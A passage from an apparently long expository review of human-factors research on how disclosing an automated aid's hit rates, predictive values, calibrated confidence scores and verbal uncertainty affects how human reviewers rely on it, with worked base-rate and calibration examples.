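To get from a hit rate to a predictive value, a reviewer also needs the base rate, meaning how common the problem is among all cases. Du and colleagues illustrate this with an airport scanner that sounds for 95% of the bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of the bags that don't. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, a bag that sets off the alarm has about a 16% chance of containing one.

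Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the scanner sounds for 95 of those. It also sounds for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 are real, or 16%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities:

P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16.

The harmless bags outnumber the dangerous ones so heavily that a small error rate among them swamps the hits.

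The scanner classifies 95% of all bags correctly, but a scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly. When problems are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how well the aid handles cases where nothing is wrong.

An alarm that is correct 16% of the time may still deserve a search every time it sounds. Du and colleagues write that, leaving aside the harm from missing a threat, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 flagged bags. But the officer cannot tell which 16, because every flagged bag has the same 16% chance of containing a threat. By the checking rule, it therefore makes sense to open either all of them or none, and the risk of a bomb justifies opening all. The officer then opens 590 bags and finds 95 of the 100 threats. The 9,410 bags that set off no alarm contain the other 5 threats, about one in 1,900, and few airports would open those bags.

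The chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues show that an alarm's hit rate does not show how often its red lights are right. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation from the laboratory that ran the Michigan experiment, reports that Manzey's group kept the alarm's sensitivity and threshold fixed and changed only how many containers were faulty. Those settings work out to a hit rate of about 80% and a correct rejection rate of about 60% in every group. Yet red lights were right 10% of the time in the group where about one container in nineteen was faulty, and 90% of the time in the group where about four in five were. A briefing that gave hit rates would have been identical for both groups.

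Predictive values have the opposite weakness, because they hold only for the base rate used to calculate them. If the Michigan aid were used where 5% of trials contained a threat instead of 30%, and its hit and correct rejection rates stayed the same, 13% of its alerts would be correct instead of 54%, and 99% of its silences would be correct instead of 92%. A manufacturer who doesn't know where a detector will be used has good reason to publish hit rates, but whoever briefs the reviewers knows or can estimate the base rate and can calculate the predictive values for them.

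### The Michigan experiment

Du and colleagues expected people to use predictive values best and hit rates worst. Predictive values give separate figures for alerts and silences, and people can act on them directly. People can also act directly on overall accuracy, but it covers both alerts and silences with one number. Hit and correct rejection rates are more detailed than overall accuracy, but to use them people must first combine them with a base rate, which most find very hard.

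They tested this on 60 students (a 61st did so badly on one task that they left him out of the analysis). In each ten-second trial, the student used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood for keeping a swarm of drones level. At the same time, the drones sent four photographs, one of which might show a person, the threat. If the aid found a threat, the screen showed a red alert and a synthetic voice announced "Danger". The student could press a button to report the threat or switch to the photographs to check. Each switch took half a second, and the student could not see the circle while looking at the photographs. Steering earned up to 10 points a trial and detection up to 5, with nothing for a wrong decision and fewer points for a slow report.

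Each student did 50 trials with each of two aids, in varying order. One was the aid in the tables above, and the other was right in 90% of trials. When the second aid gave an alert, it was right 78% of the time, and when it gave no alert, it was right 97% of the time. The researchers told a third of the students each aid's overall accuracy, a third its predictive values, and a third its hit and correct rejection rates. They first explained to each student how to calculate their group's figures and had them work through an example until they got it right. The figures then stayed on the screen, and after every trial the students saw whether their decision had been correct.

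| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right in 74% of trials** | | | |
| Reported an alert without looking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Accepted silence without looking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Correct detection decisions | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Combined score per trial (of 15) | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **Aid right in 90% of trials** | | | |
| Reported an alert without looking | 58% | 48% | 55% |
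| Accepted silence without looking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Correct detection decisions | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Combined score per trial (of 15) | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The main difference was in how students responded when the aid was silent. With the less reliable aid, those who knew the predictive values accepted its silence about twice as often as the others. Differences in how students treated alerts were not statistically significant. Neither were differences in trust ratings or detection accuracy, so a study of only those two outcomes would have suggested that the choice of measure doesn't matter. Combined scores were significantly lower with hit and correct rejection rates than with predictive values or overall accuracy, and predictive values did not produce significantly higher scores than overall accuracy.

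Silence mattered because, under the scoring, students could gain little by checking the photographs when the aid was silent. With the less reliable aid, only 2 of the 26 silent trials contained a threat, so checking all 26 could win at most 10 points, or less than 0.4 per check. Of the 24 alerts, 11 were false, and checking all 24 could save up to 55 points, or about 2.3 per check, minus something for slower reports of the real threats. A check was therefore worth up to six times as much after an alert as after a silence. Students given the predictive values behaved as if they knew this, checking about three-quarters of the alerts and a sixth of the silences. Students given the overall figure checked two-thirds of the alerts and half of the silences, and those given the hit and correct rejection rates checked even more of the silences.

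One possible reason is that some people read the 69% correct rejection rate as the chance that a silence was safe, which would make silences look risky. Du and colleagues mention earlier research in which people confuse these two probabilities. The misreading would explain why that group checked so many silences, but not why they also checked most of the alerts, since the same mistake would have made an alert look 87% reliable.

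Du and colleagues judge how appropriately each group relied on the aid by using the predictive value as the ideal. They reason that if 92% of silences are safe, a person should accept 92% of them and check the rest. This has the same flaw as the advice to the airport officer, because a student who checks a random 8% of silences will mostly check safe ones. Schuler found that the best strategy for a version of this task was to treat every alert alike and every silence alike. By that standard, accepting 84% of silences fell short of the ideal, which was probably to accept all of them, but it was still much closer than the other groups came. Schuler's result also casts doubt on the claim that students checked alerts much more than they should have, because nearly half of the less reliable aid's alerts were false.

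Schuler also split each block of the experiment into halves and counted the students who settled on one consistent response. By the second half with the less reliable aid, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values consistently accepted the aid's silence without looking, compared with 2 of those given the overall figure and 5 of those given hit and correct rejection rates. In this last group, the number who consistently checked when the aid was silent rose from 6 to 11, even though the students saw after each trial whether they had been right and the checks hardly ever found anything.

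Better figures did not make anyone better at finding threats, and with the more reliable aid students were right about as often as the aid would have been alone. Steering did improve, because people who did not check when the aid was silent and there was no threat had more time to steer. Du and colleagues conclude that briefings should not simply present hit and correct rejection rates. They acknowledge that they did not tell participants the base rate, so the students with hit rates lacked a number they needed. They also used percentages rather than counts, and set both aids to produce more false alarms than misses. They note that real threats are usually much rarer than 30% and expect predictive values to help more when an aid is silent most of the time, which is reasonable but untested here. No group worked without any figure, so the experiment can rank the three kinds of disclosure but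 can't show that any of them is better than saying nothing.

### Does the choice of figure explain the conflicting results?

Du and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments on disclosure had conflicting results because they disclosed different information.

The best support comes from research on combat identification, where an aid helps a soldier decide whether a figure is on their own side. A device on the rifle sends out a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, which Du and colleagues review, the aid's "friend" answers were always right, but "unknown" could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend the system had failed to recognise. An overall reliability figure would have been a poor guide, because "friend" answers needed no checking while "unknown" answers needed a lot. The experiment used aids that were 67%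 and 80% reliable. The half of the participants who were given the positive predictive value relied on the aid more appropriately than the others.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed this up in 2011 by varying how the soldier saw the predictive value. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a patch of scattered coloured cells whose mix represents the proportion, and either combined it with the display of the target's identity or kept the two separate. People relied on the aid more appropriately, and told targets apart better, with the mesh and with the combined display. So how a measure is displayed matters as well as which measure is chosen.

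However, Du and colleagues cite Bagheri and Jamieson, who in 2004 disclosed what was in effect a hit rate and found no sign of a benefit. This was a single experiment, and its comparison group came from an earlier study. The evidence that disclosing overall accuracy helps is also weaker than the review suggests. Dzindolet's group found that it improved people's ratings of an aid, and participants in Walliser's drone experiment made more mistakes when they had performance information and one drone was unreliable.

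*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested a briefing on an aid's response bias rather than its predictive value. Seventy students at Dalhousie University looked for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It had two settings, one of which raised fewer false alarms and missed more mines. Overall accuracy was the same in both, so the usual single figure would not have shown the difference. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts.

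| Setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine | Overall accuracy | Boxes that marked a mine | Unmarked images that were clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 6 | 11 | 83% | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 12 | 5 | 83% | 79% | 88% |

Before each block of images, half the students were told which setting the aid was on, what percentage of false alarms to expect, and that the setting might also change how many mines the aid detected. These students trusted the aid more. They also kept a steadier standard across settings for deciding that something was a mine, while the other students became readier to report mines when the aid flagged more of them. Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier standard as the better response, because mines were equally common in both blocks. But the briefing did not improve students' ability to tell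 mines from other objects. Across both groups, students scored 81% and 82% with the aid and 84% without it in a later block, so the briefing increased trust in an aid that wasn't helping them.

The briefing itself confused two rates. It told students that the aid would raise a false alarm on 12% or 24% of the trials, but those were its false alarm rates on images without a mine. As shares of all trials, the figures were 6% and 12%. If experimenters who study these rates can confuse them in a short script, a department that briefs its own staff probably will too. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing the positive predictive value next. The table would have shown the students that boxes deserved more trust at one setting and empty images at the other.

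Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes an email from Justin Hollands, who worked on the combat identification studies, in which he wrote that participants who knew a target detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. By contrast, the mine hunters who knew their aid's setting were less influenced by it. Both responses may be sensible, depending on whether the aid's bias suits the situation, but a few sentences in an email are not enough to explain why the results differ.

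The choice of figure can't be the whole explanation, because some experiments with predictive information found no benefit. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher's group, which Du and colleagues cite, rings on a sonar display showed how likely each return was to be a target, but people became no better at distinguishing targets from noise. Schuler then ran the comparison missing from the Michigan experiment. In the same drone task, 26 people received predictive values, 26 received the same values as frequencies, and 26 received no figure. The last group's data came from an earlier experiment in the dissertation. Over 100 trials, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed alerts, how often they accepted silence, or how well they scored.

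This result is weaker evidence against giving reviewers predictive values than it seems. The aid's alerts were real 67% of the time and its silences were safe 75% of the time, so someone who learned these numbers had little reason to treat alerts and silences differently. Treating them differently had helped in the first experiment, where the numbers were 54% and 92%. All the participants also got feedback after every trial, so they could learn the predictive values without any arithmetic by seeing how often alerts and silences turned out to be right. The group without a figure changed its behaviour more gradually, which is consistent with learning from feedback. Schuler also pooled earlier experiments and found that people follow alerts more often as the positive predictive value rises and accept silence more often as the negative predictive value rises.

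Part of the disagreement between studies therefore seems to come from the task. Predictive values can save effort when alerts and silences differ widely in reliability and people have other work to do instead of checking the more reliable ones. Workers in Yin's speed-dating experiments had nothing to check and no second task, so this benefit could not have appeared whichever figure they read. The same reasoning applies to aids that don't sound alarms. A loan officer whose software recommends acceptance or refusal would want to know how often each recommendation is right, and would learn little from a single figure if the software is nearly always right about acceptances but often wrong about refusals.

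### Counts instead of percentages

Suppose an aid goes through 1,000 cases, of which 10 contain a real problem, and flags 9 of the 10 along with 49 harmless cases. A briefing could say that 9 of 58 flags were real. Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies, because someone would get them by going through the cases and keeping a tally, and they already reflect the base rate. The briefing could instead say that the aid flags 9 of every 10 problems and 5 of every 100 harmless cases. These are also counts, but they are normalised frequencies, which set the size of each group in advance and so leave out the base rate. The reader would then need Bayes' rule to work out what share of flags are real.

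Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in 1995 that natural frequencies make the calculation simpler. Schuler describes how they later gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, covering 35 articles and 226 estimates of performance, also found that people reason better with natural frequencies. The effect is well supported, but more than half of the physicians' answers were wrong even with natural frequencies.

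In those studies, people had to calculate the predictive value themselves. In Schuler's experiment, the group with frequencies received precalculated predictive values, so the main difficulty that frequencies remove was already gone. The lack of a difference in scores suggests that once reviewers have the right figure, expressing it as counts does little to improve their performance. This does not contradict the findings on physicians.

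The format did affect how many people accepted the aid's silence without looking. In the last quarter of the experiment, 10 of the 26 people given frequencies did so consistently, compared with 5 of those given percentages and 4 of those given no figure. It is doubtful that this was an improvement, since there was a threat in a quarter of the silent cases and the people who did this scored no better as a group. "3 of 4 silences were safe" may sound more reassuring than 75%, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

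Counts also show reviewers how much evidence supports a percentage, a use that none of these experiments examined. A reviewer who reads that 16% of flags are real can't tell whether the figure comes from 58 flags or 58,000. If it comes from 9 real flags out of 58, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 27%.

Counting how many flags were correct is fairly easy, since reviewers look at flagged cases anyway. Counting how many unflagged cases really had no problem requires someone to check them, and few workplaces have a reason to do that routinely. Without such checks, nobody knows the negative predictive value, which made the most difference to how the Michigan students spent their time.

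## Does showing the aid's confidence in each case help?

Predictive values give reviewers one figure for all alerts and another for all cases without an alert. A confidence score is more specific because the aid attaches a separate probability to each output. If the airport scanner showed 60% on some flagged bags and 2% on others, the officer would know which bags to search most carefully, provided that the bags marked 60% did contain threats more often.

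### What makes a score useful

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right, so about 80% of the outputs scored at 80% should be correct. A reviewer's calibration is the same idea applied to the reviewer's belief. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days, of which only 70% turn out wet. Modern neural networks are often overconfident in this way.

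The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the outputs into groups by score, takes the gap between score and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = sum over groups of (share of outputs in the group) × |actual accuracy − average score|.

The table shows three imaginary aids, each of which is right in 80 cases out of 100.

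| Aid | Score shown | Outputs with that score | Right outputs | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| | 65% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| | 90% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Same score for everything | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The overconfident aid has a calibration error of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 25 = 15.4 percentage points. The other two have none.

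Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds any error, and each missed error wastes 100 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%. With the well-calibrated aid, the reviewer checks the 40 outputs marked 65% and accepts the rest. The checks take 800 minutes and the 6 missed errors waste 600, for a total of 1,400. With the aid that marks every output 80%, the reviewer loses 2,000 minutes whether they check all the outputs or none. A reviewer who believes the overconfident aid's scores expects error rates of 1% and 10%, checks nothing, and also loses 2,000. But a reviewer who has learned that outputs this aid marks 90% are right 65% of the time can check the same 40 outputs and lose only 1,400.

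Calibration therefore isn't enough, and a reviewer can sometimes do without it. The aid that scores everything at 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help reviewers choose cases. The overconfident aid is badly calibrated, but it gives its wrong outputs lower scores on average than its right ones. A score can't improve reviewers' discrimination without that difference.

### Pilots and an icing aid

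An early success came from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, which the system kept updating.

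The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The comparison group had an overall accuracy figure, so the experiment tests what a case-by-case score adds to that figure.

The confidence scores in this experiment were unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reviews the study, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. This strategy rejects one good recommendation for every three bad ones, so it works well even for pilots who cannot judge individual recommendations.

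*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports an experiment with a less informative score. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, with a recommendation from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

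On missions labeled "somewhat confident", students rejected more of the aid's wrong recommendations, but also more of its right ones. They also took longer and reported a heavier workload. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones was no different between the two labels. Overall, students with labels did no better than students without them on any measure, including speed and trust.

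Much of the contrast is probably due to how often the low-confidence advice was right, which was 25% of the time for the pilots and 60% for the students. The pilots' low-confidence advice was wrong often enough that they could decide what to do from the score alone. The students could not. Each label appeared on about half of the missions, so a student who always followed the aid would get about 150 of 200 right (90 + 60), while one who followed it only when it was highly confident and otherwise picked the other vehicle would get about 130 (90 + 40). The label could therefore help only by prompting students to examine the recommendation more effectively, and although they examined it for longer, they did no better.

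*Transparency* also suggests that a confidence score matters more when people are busy. Graded likelihood alarms helped in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiments, where participants had a second task, but the students choosing vehicles had only one. The idea seems plausible, since predictive values helped the Michigan students mainly by freeing time for steering, but it remains a conjecture because the vehicle experiment had no comparison group with a second task.

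### Reliance that follows the score without better decisions

A confidence score can also lead people to rely on an aid more appropriately without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the worker saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, and how many people out of ten with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, workers judged 40 more, first alone and then with help from a machine-learning model, when they chose whether to keep their own answer or take the model's.

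Half the workers saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. The scores were well calibrated, and the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Some workers saw the model's prediction before choosing, while others had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the prediction.

Workers who were not shown the model's confidence scores took its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Workers who saw the scores took the answer much more often when confidence was above 80%, and about as often as the other workers, or slightly less, when it was lower. This held even when they could not see the model's prediction. Careful calibration of trust should produce this pattern, which is much closer to case-by-case judgement than anything an overall accuracy figure produced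 in Yin's experiments.

Yet final accuracy did not improve significantly. The workers alone were right in about 65% of cases and the model in 75%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the workers, who were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. So a low score was a correct sign that the model might be wrong, but the workers' own answer was no more likely to be right. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model anyway, so there were few answers to change.

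For workers who couldn't otherwise tell where the model was wrong, the best policy in every confidence band was to accept its answer. To benefit from seeing a low score, a person needs a different source of knowledge. Suppose a model gives 100 cases a confidence score of 55% and is right in 55 of them. A reviewer who would get 50 of those cases right alone does worse by overruling the model, while one who can phone the applicants and get 70 right adds 15 correct answers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from the model in some conditions and telling workers about it. But the model without marital status was only one percentage point less accurate on test data, and knowing about the omission made no clear difference.

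Each condition had only nine workers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. As in Yin's experiments, the workers also had nothing to check the aid's answers against, whereas a reviewer with the source documents can use low scores to decide which answers to verify.

They compare their study with an earlier one by Lai and Tan, in which people had to spot deceptive text. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Accuracy figures and explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. People's accuracy still rose because the AI was so much better at the task than they were. When the gap is this large, a general rise in trust can look like better judgement.

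### Does calibrating the score change what people do?

More recent work has examined whether reviewers notice the quality of the confidence score. Nizri and colleagues trained neural networks to predict rain in Australia and loan repayment, then applied a standard correction that cut the calibration error from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. The networks' accuracy stayed at about 80%.

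In the rain task, 150 online workers imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw the chance of rain on each of 20 days, rated how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 workers rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the model's estimate of repayment and could revise their rating. They earned a bonus for good decisions. Each worker saw one version of the model's scores, and the researchers measured how closely people's ratings followed those scores.

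Calibration on its own made almost no difference. People's actions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and they reported similar trust in both. A calibration error of 6 to 9 points may be too small for anyone to notice in 20 cases.

Nizri and colleagues further corrected the calibrated scores using prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. In both tasks, people's actions followed the corrected scores significantly more closely than the calibrated ones, but their trust ratings did not change. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the values the study used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The correction exaggerates the displayed scores to cancel this distortion, so an 80% chance appears as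 roughly 90%.

Nizri and colleagues measured trust ratings and how closely people's actions matched the scores, but not how many loans people got right, so a closer match doesn't show that decisions improved. Exaggerated scores are also further apart, which may simply make it easier to treat cases differently. The correction also makes the displayed scores deliberately inaccurate, so a reviewer who uses the checking rule would read a true error rate of 20% as 10% and might stop checking when they shouldn't.

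They also cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI appear more confident than it was improved people's final accuracy. Such exaggeration helps when people give good advice too little weight, but it could do harm when a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's remaining errors.

In a control version, the scores looked much like the exaggerated ones but were unrelated to the actual outcomes. People followed these scores less and trusted them least. So people who saw outcomes noticed that the scores were worthless, even though they didn't respond to smaller differences in calibration.

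### Learning to reinterpret a distorted score

A badly calibrated confidence score may still be useful if people can learn, for example, that the aid is right only 65% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with the AI's confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. Participants found out immediately whether their judgement was correct.

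There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the only way to succeed was to learn what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every group, so always accepting or always rejecting its answers would give 50% accuracy. The groups differed in how the scores related to whether the AI was right.

| AI's scores | How to read them | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
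|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Probably right above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Probably right only above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Probably right above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Probably right below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within 50 trials. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they were accepting 92% of its right ones. They had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since a general loss of trust would have lowered both figures.

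Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a small model in which a person turns the displayed score into a belief about how likely the AI is to be right:

log-odds of belief = b + w × log-odds of score.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number b is general trust, which raises or lowers belief at every score, and w is sensitivity, or how much belief changes with the score. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Someone with those values believes an AI is right about 29% of the time when it shows 10%, about 65% when it shows 50%, and about 89% when it shows 90%.

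After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the gap between the belief and what happened. Sensitivity, w, changes most after an extreme score and not at all after a score of 50%. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from around 0.5 to almost 3, so people became more sceptical in general and paid more attention to the score. Average agreement alone would have shown only the increased scepticism.

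The reversed scores were much harder to use. About 44% of people in that group failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. In the model, the people who failed ended with a sensitivity near zero, meaning they had learned to ignore the score but not to interpret it in reverse.

The conditions favoured learning. Someone who interpreted these scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and few real aids have scores that separate right from wrong outputs so cleanly. Participants also got feedback on every trial, unlike most reviewers, and had no judgement of their own that might interfere. An organisation that keeps records could spare its reviewers this learning by working out how often past outputs with each score were correct and showing that figure instead, but the experiment didn't test this.

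### Probabilities compared with explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared showing people an AI's probabilities with other kinds of support. In one experiment, 100 university students solved ten hard visual puzzles, choosing the missing picture from eight options. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI's answer, and others saw the answer with additional information, such as the AI's probability for each option or an explanation written by a language model. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

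The study measured how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they rejected its answer and found the correct one when it was wrong. In a second experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right six times out of ten.

| Support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
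|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | | |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people shown probabilities recovered from an average of 1.5 of the AI's four wrong answers, compared with 0.65 for people shown explanations. They also agreed with about 0.5 fewer of its six right answers, so the net gain was about a third of a puzzle per person. Differences between the support groups were not statistically significant for recovery (p = 0.055), agreement or overall accuracy. All the groups with AI support did much better than people working alone, who got 24.6% right, so most of the benefit came from the AI's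 answer.

Even if the difference in recovery is real, the experiment doesn't show that the probabilities caused it. The probability group got answers from a neural network built for these puzzles, while the explanation group got answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, so wrong answers may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other. The probabilities also covered all eight options, so unlike a single confidence score, they may have helped people find the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one.

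The score did contain information that people failed to use. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the responses from the probability group. If the gap between the two highest probabilities was large enough, the rule accepted the AI's answer, and otherwise it kept the person's answer. The resulting answers matched 95% of the AI's right answers and were right in 31.2% of the cases the AI got wrong, for an overall accuracy of 69.5%. That was nine points higher than the accuracy of the people whose answers the rule reused, mostly because the rule restored right answers that the AI had given with fairly high confidence and people had overruled. The calculation reuses existing responses, so the rule would still need a trial with new people.

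On the LSAT questions, showing probabilities didn't help. People who saw them recovered from the AI's wrong answers more often than people who saw only its answer, but they agreed less often with its right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. If anything, they became more sceptical of all the AI's answers. Cohen and colleagues note that the language model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on these questions, so the probabilities did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

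Explanations did best on the LSAT questions, where they raised both agreement and recovery. The pattern on the puzzles was the opposite, but the experiments also differed in model, participants and subject matter. The results are therefore poor evidence for a general ranking of scores and explanations, though they are a reason to test a score on the actual task before relying on it.

### When people disregard the score

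The students in these experiments mostly worked on unfamiliar tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead studied experts, running quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents built by other people. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before deciding on a final answer.

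The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. But confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to an AI's answer. One of the researchers reviewed recordings of the games and found that when players revised an answer, they cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, the explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%.

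On this evidence, ignoring the scores was sensible. Following them led to the right answer 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when players relied on their own knowledge. Each agent came from a different builder and had its own way of producing a score, so one agent's 90% did not mean the same as another's. In one example, an agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The same problem arises whenever reviewers see scores from several aids, and calibrating each aid on the same set of cases would reduce it.

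Players used agreement between the AI agents as their own confidence signal. When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the agents disagreed. But agreement could also mislead teams: when one agent confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt the other agent's correct answer in 64.5% of cases.

Over the tournament, teams also got better at choosing between disagreeing agents, from 27.1% right to 75.0%. They seem to have learned from watching the agents, much as the people in *Learning to Trust* learned from feedback. These are observations from real games, not a controlled experiment. Players may have considered a score without mentioning it, and agents may have been more confident on easier questions.

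People sometimes reject an aid's verdict even when it is shown with high confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments (2025)*, participants read truthful and deceptive statements, each shown with an AI's verdict and one of five levels of confidence. They wrongly rejected the AI's confident verdicts that someone was lying. A plausible reason is that accusing someone feels worse than believing a lie. If so, people would be more reluctant to accept a verdict of lying than a verdict of truthfulness with the same confidence score.

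### Uncertainty in words

People can misread words such as "somewhat confident", so the vehicle experiment trained students to read its confidence phrases as 60% and 90%. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, rarely give such definitions. *U-Lens* (2026) lists several ways these models express uncertainty in words, including hedges, statements of confidence and remarks about which parts of an answer may be unreliable. These fit naturally into a conversation, and earlier research has found that they affect people's trust, reliance and performance. An AI agent's report that it has finished a task is also a claim in words, usually without a confidence score.

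A language model's usual tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) traces part of the problem to training on people's preferences, because users prefer answers that sound certain. Adding expressions of uncertainty tends to reduce people's reliance on language models, according to the review of earlier work in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a 2025 study in which people trusted answers with a medium level of uncertainty more.

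Less reliance is an improvement only if the model hedges on the answers it gets wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong and hedges on 30 of them. If it hedges at random, about 6 of the hedged answers are wrong and 24 are right, so a reader who discards them loses four right answers for each wrong one. If 15 of the 30 hedged answers are wrong, the reader loses only one right answer for each wrong one. Average reliance falls by the same amount in both cases.

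Explaining why the model is uncertain doesn't seem to add much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, who read an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and neither confidence nor self-reported reliance on the AI differed significantly between the groups. People were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, with or without an explanation. They were also slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct, but this doesn't show that they could identify the wrong advice.

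The level of detail at which uncertainty is shown also affects how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people saw an AI's uncertainty for its whole answer, for the relations it asserted between things, or for individual tokens (words or word fragments). Showing uncertainty for tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing it for the whole answer or for relations made people less confident in their own final answers.

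Unlike most studies of confidence, the experiment also counted how often people clicked on links and searched the web. People who saw marks on relations did less of both and said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information, though they did not agree with its answers more often. They may have assumed that the unmarked parts had already been checked. But the marks also came from the AI, so an error it made with confidence would be unmarked, and a reader who had stopped searching would have no other way to find it.

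## Why can explaining an aid's errors raise trust in it?

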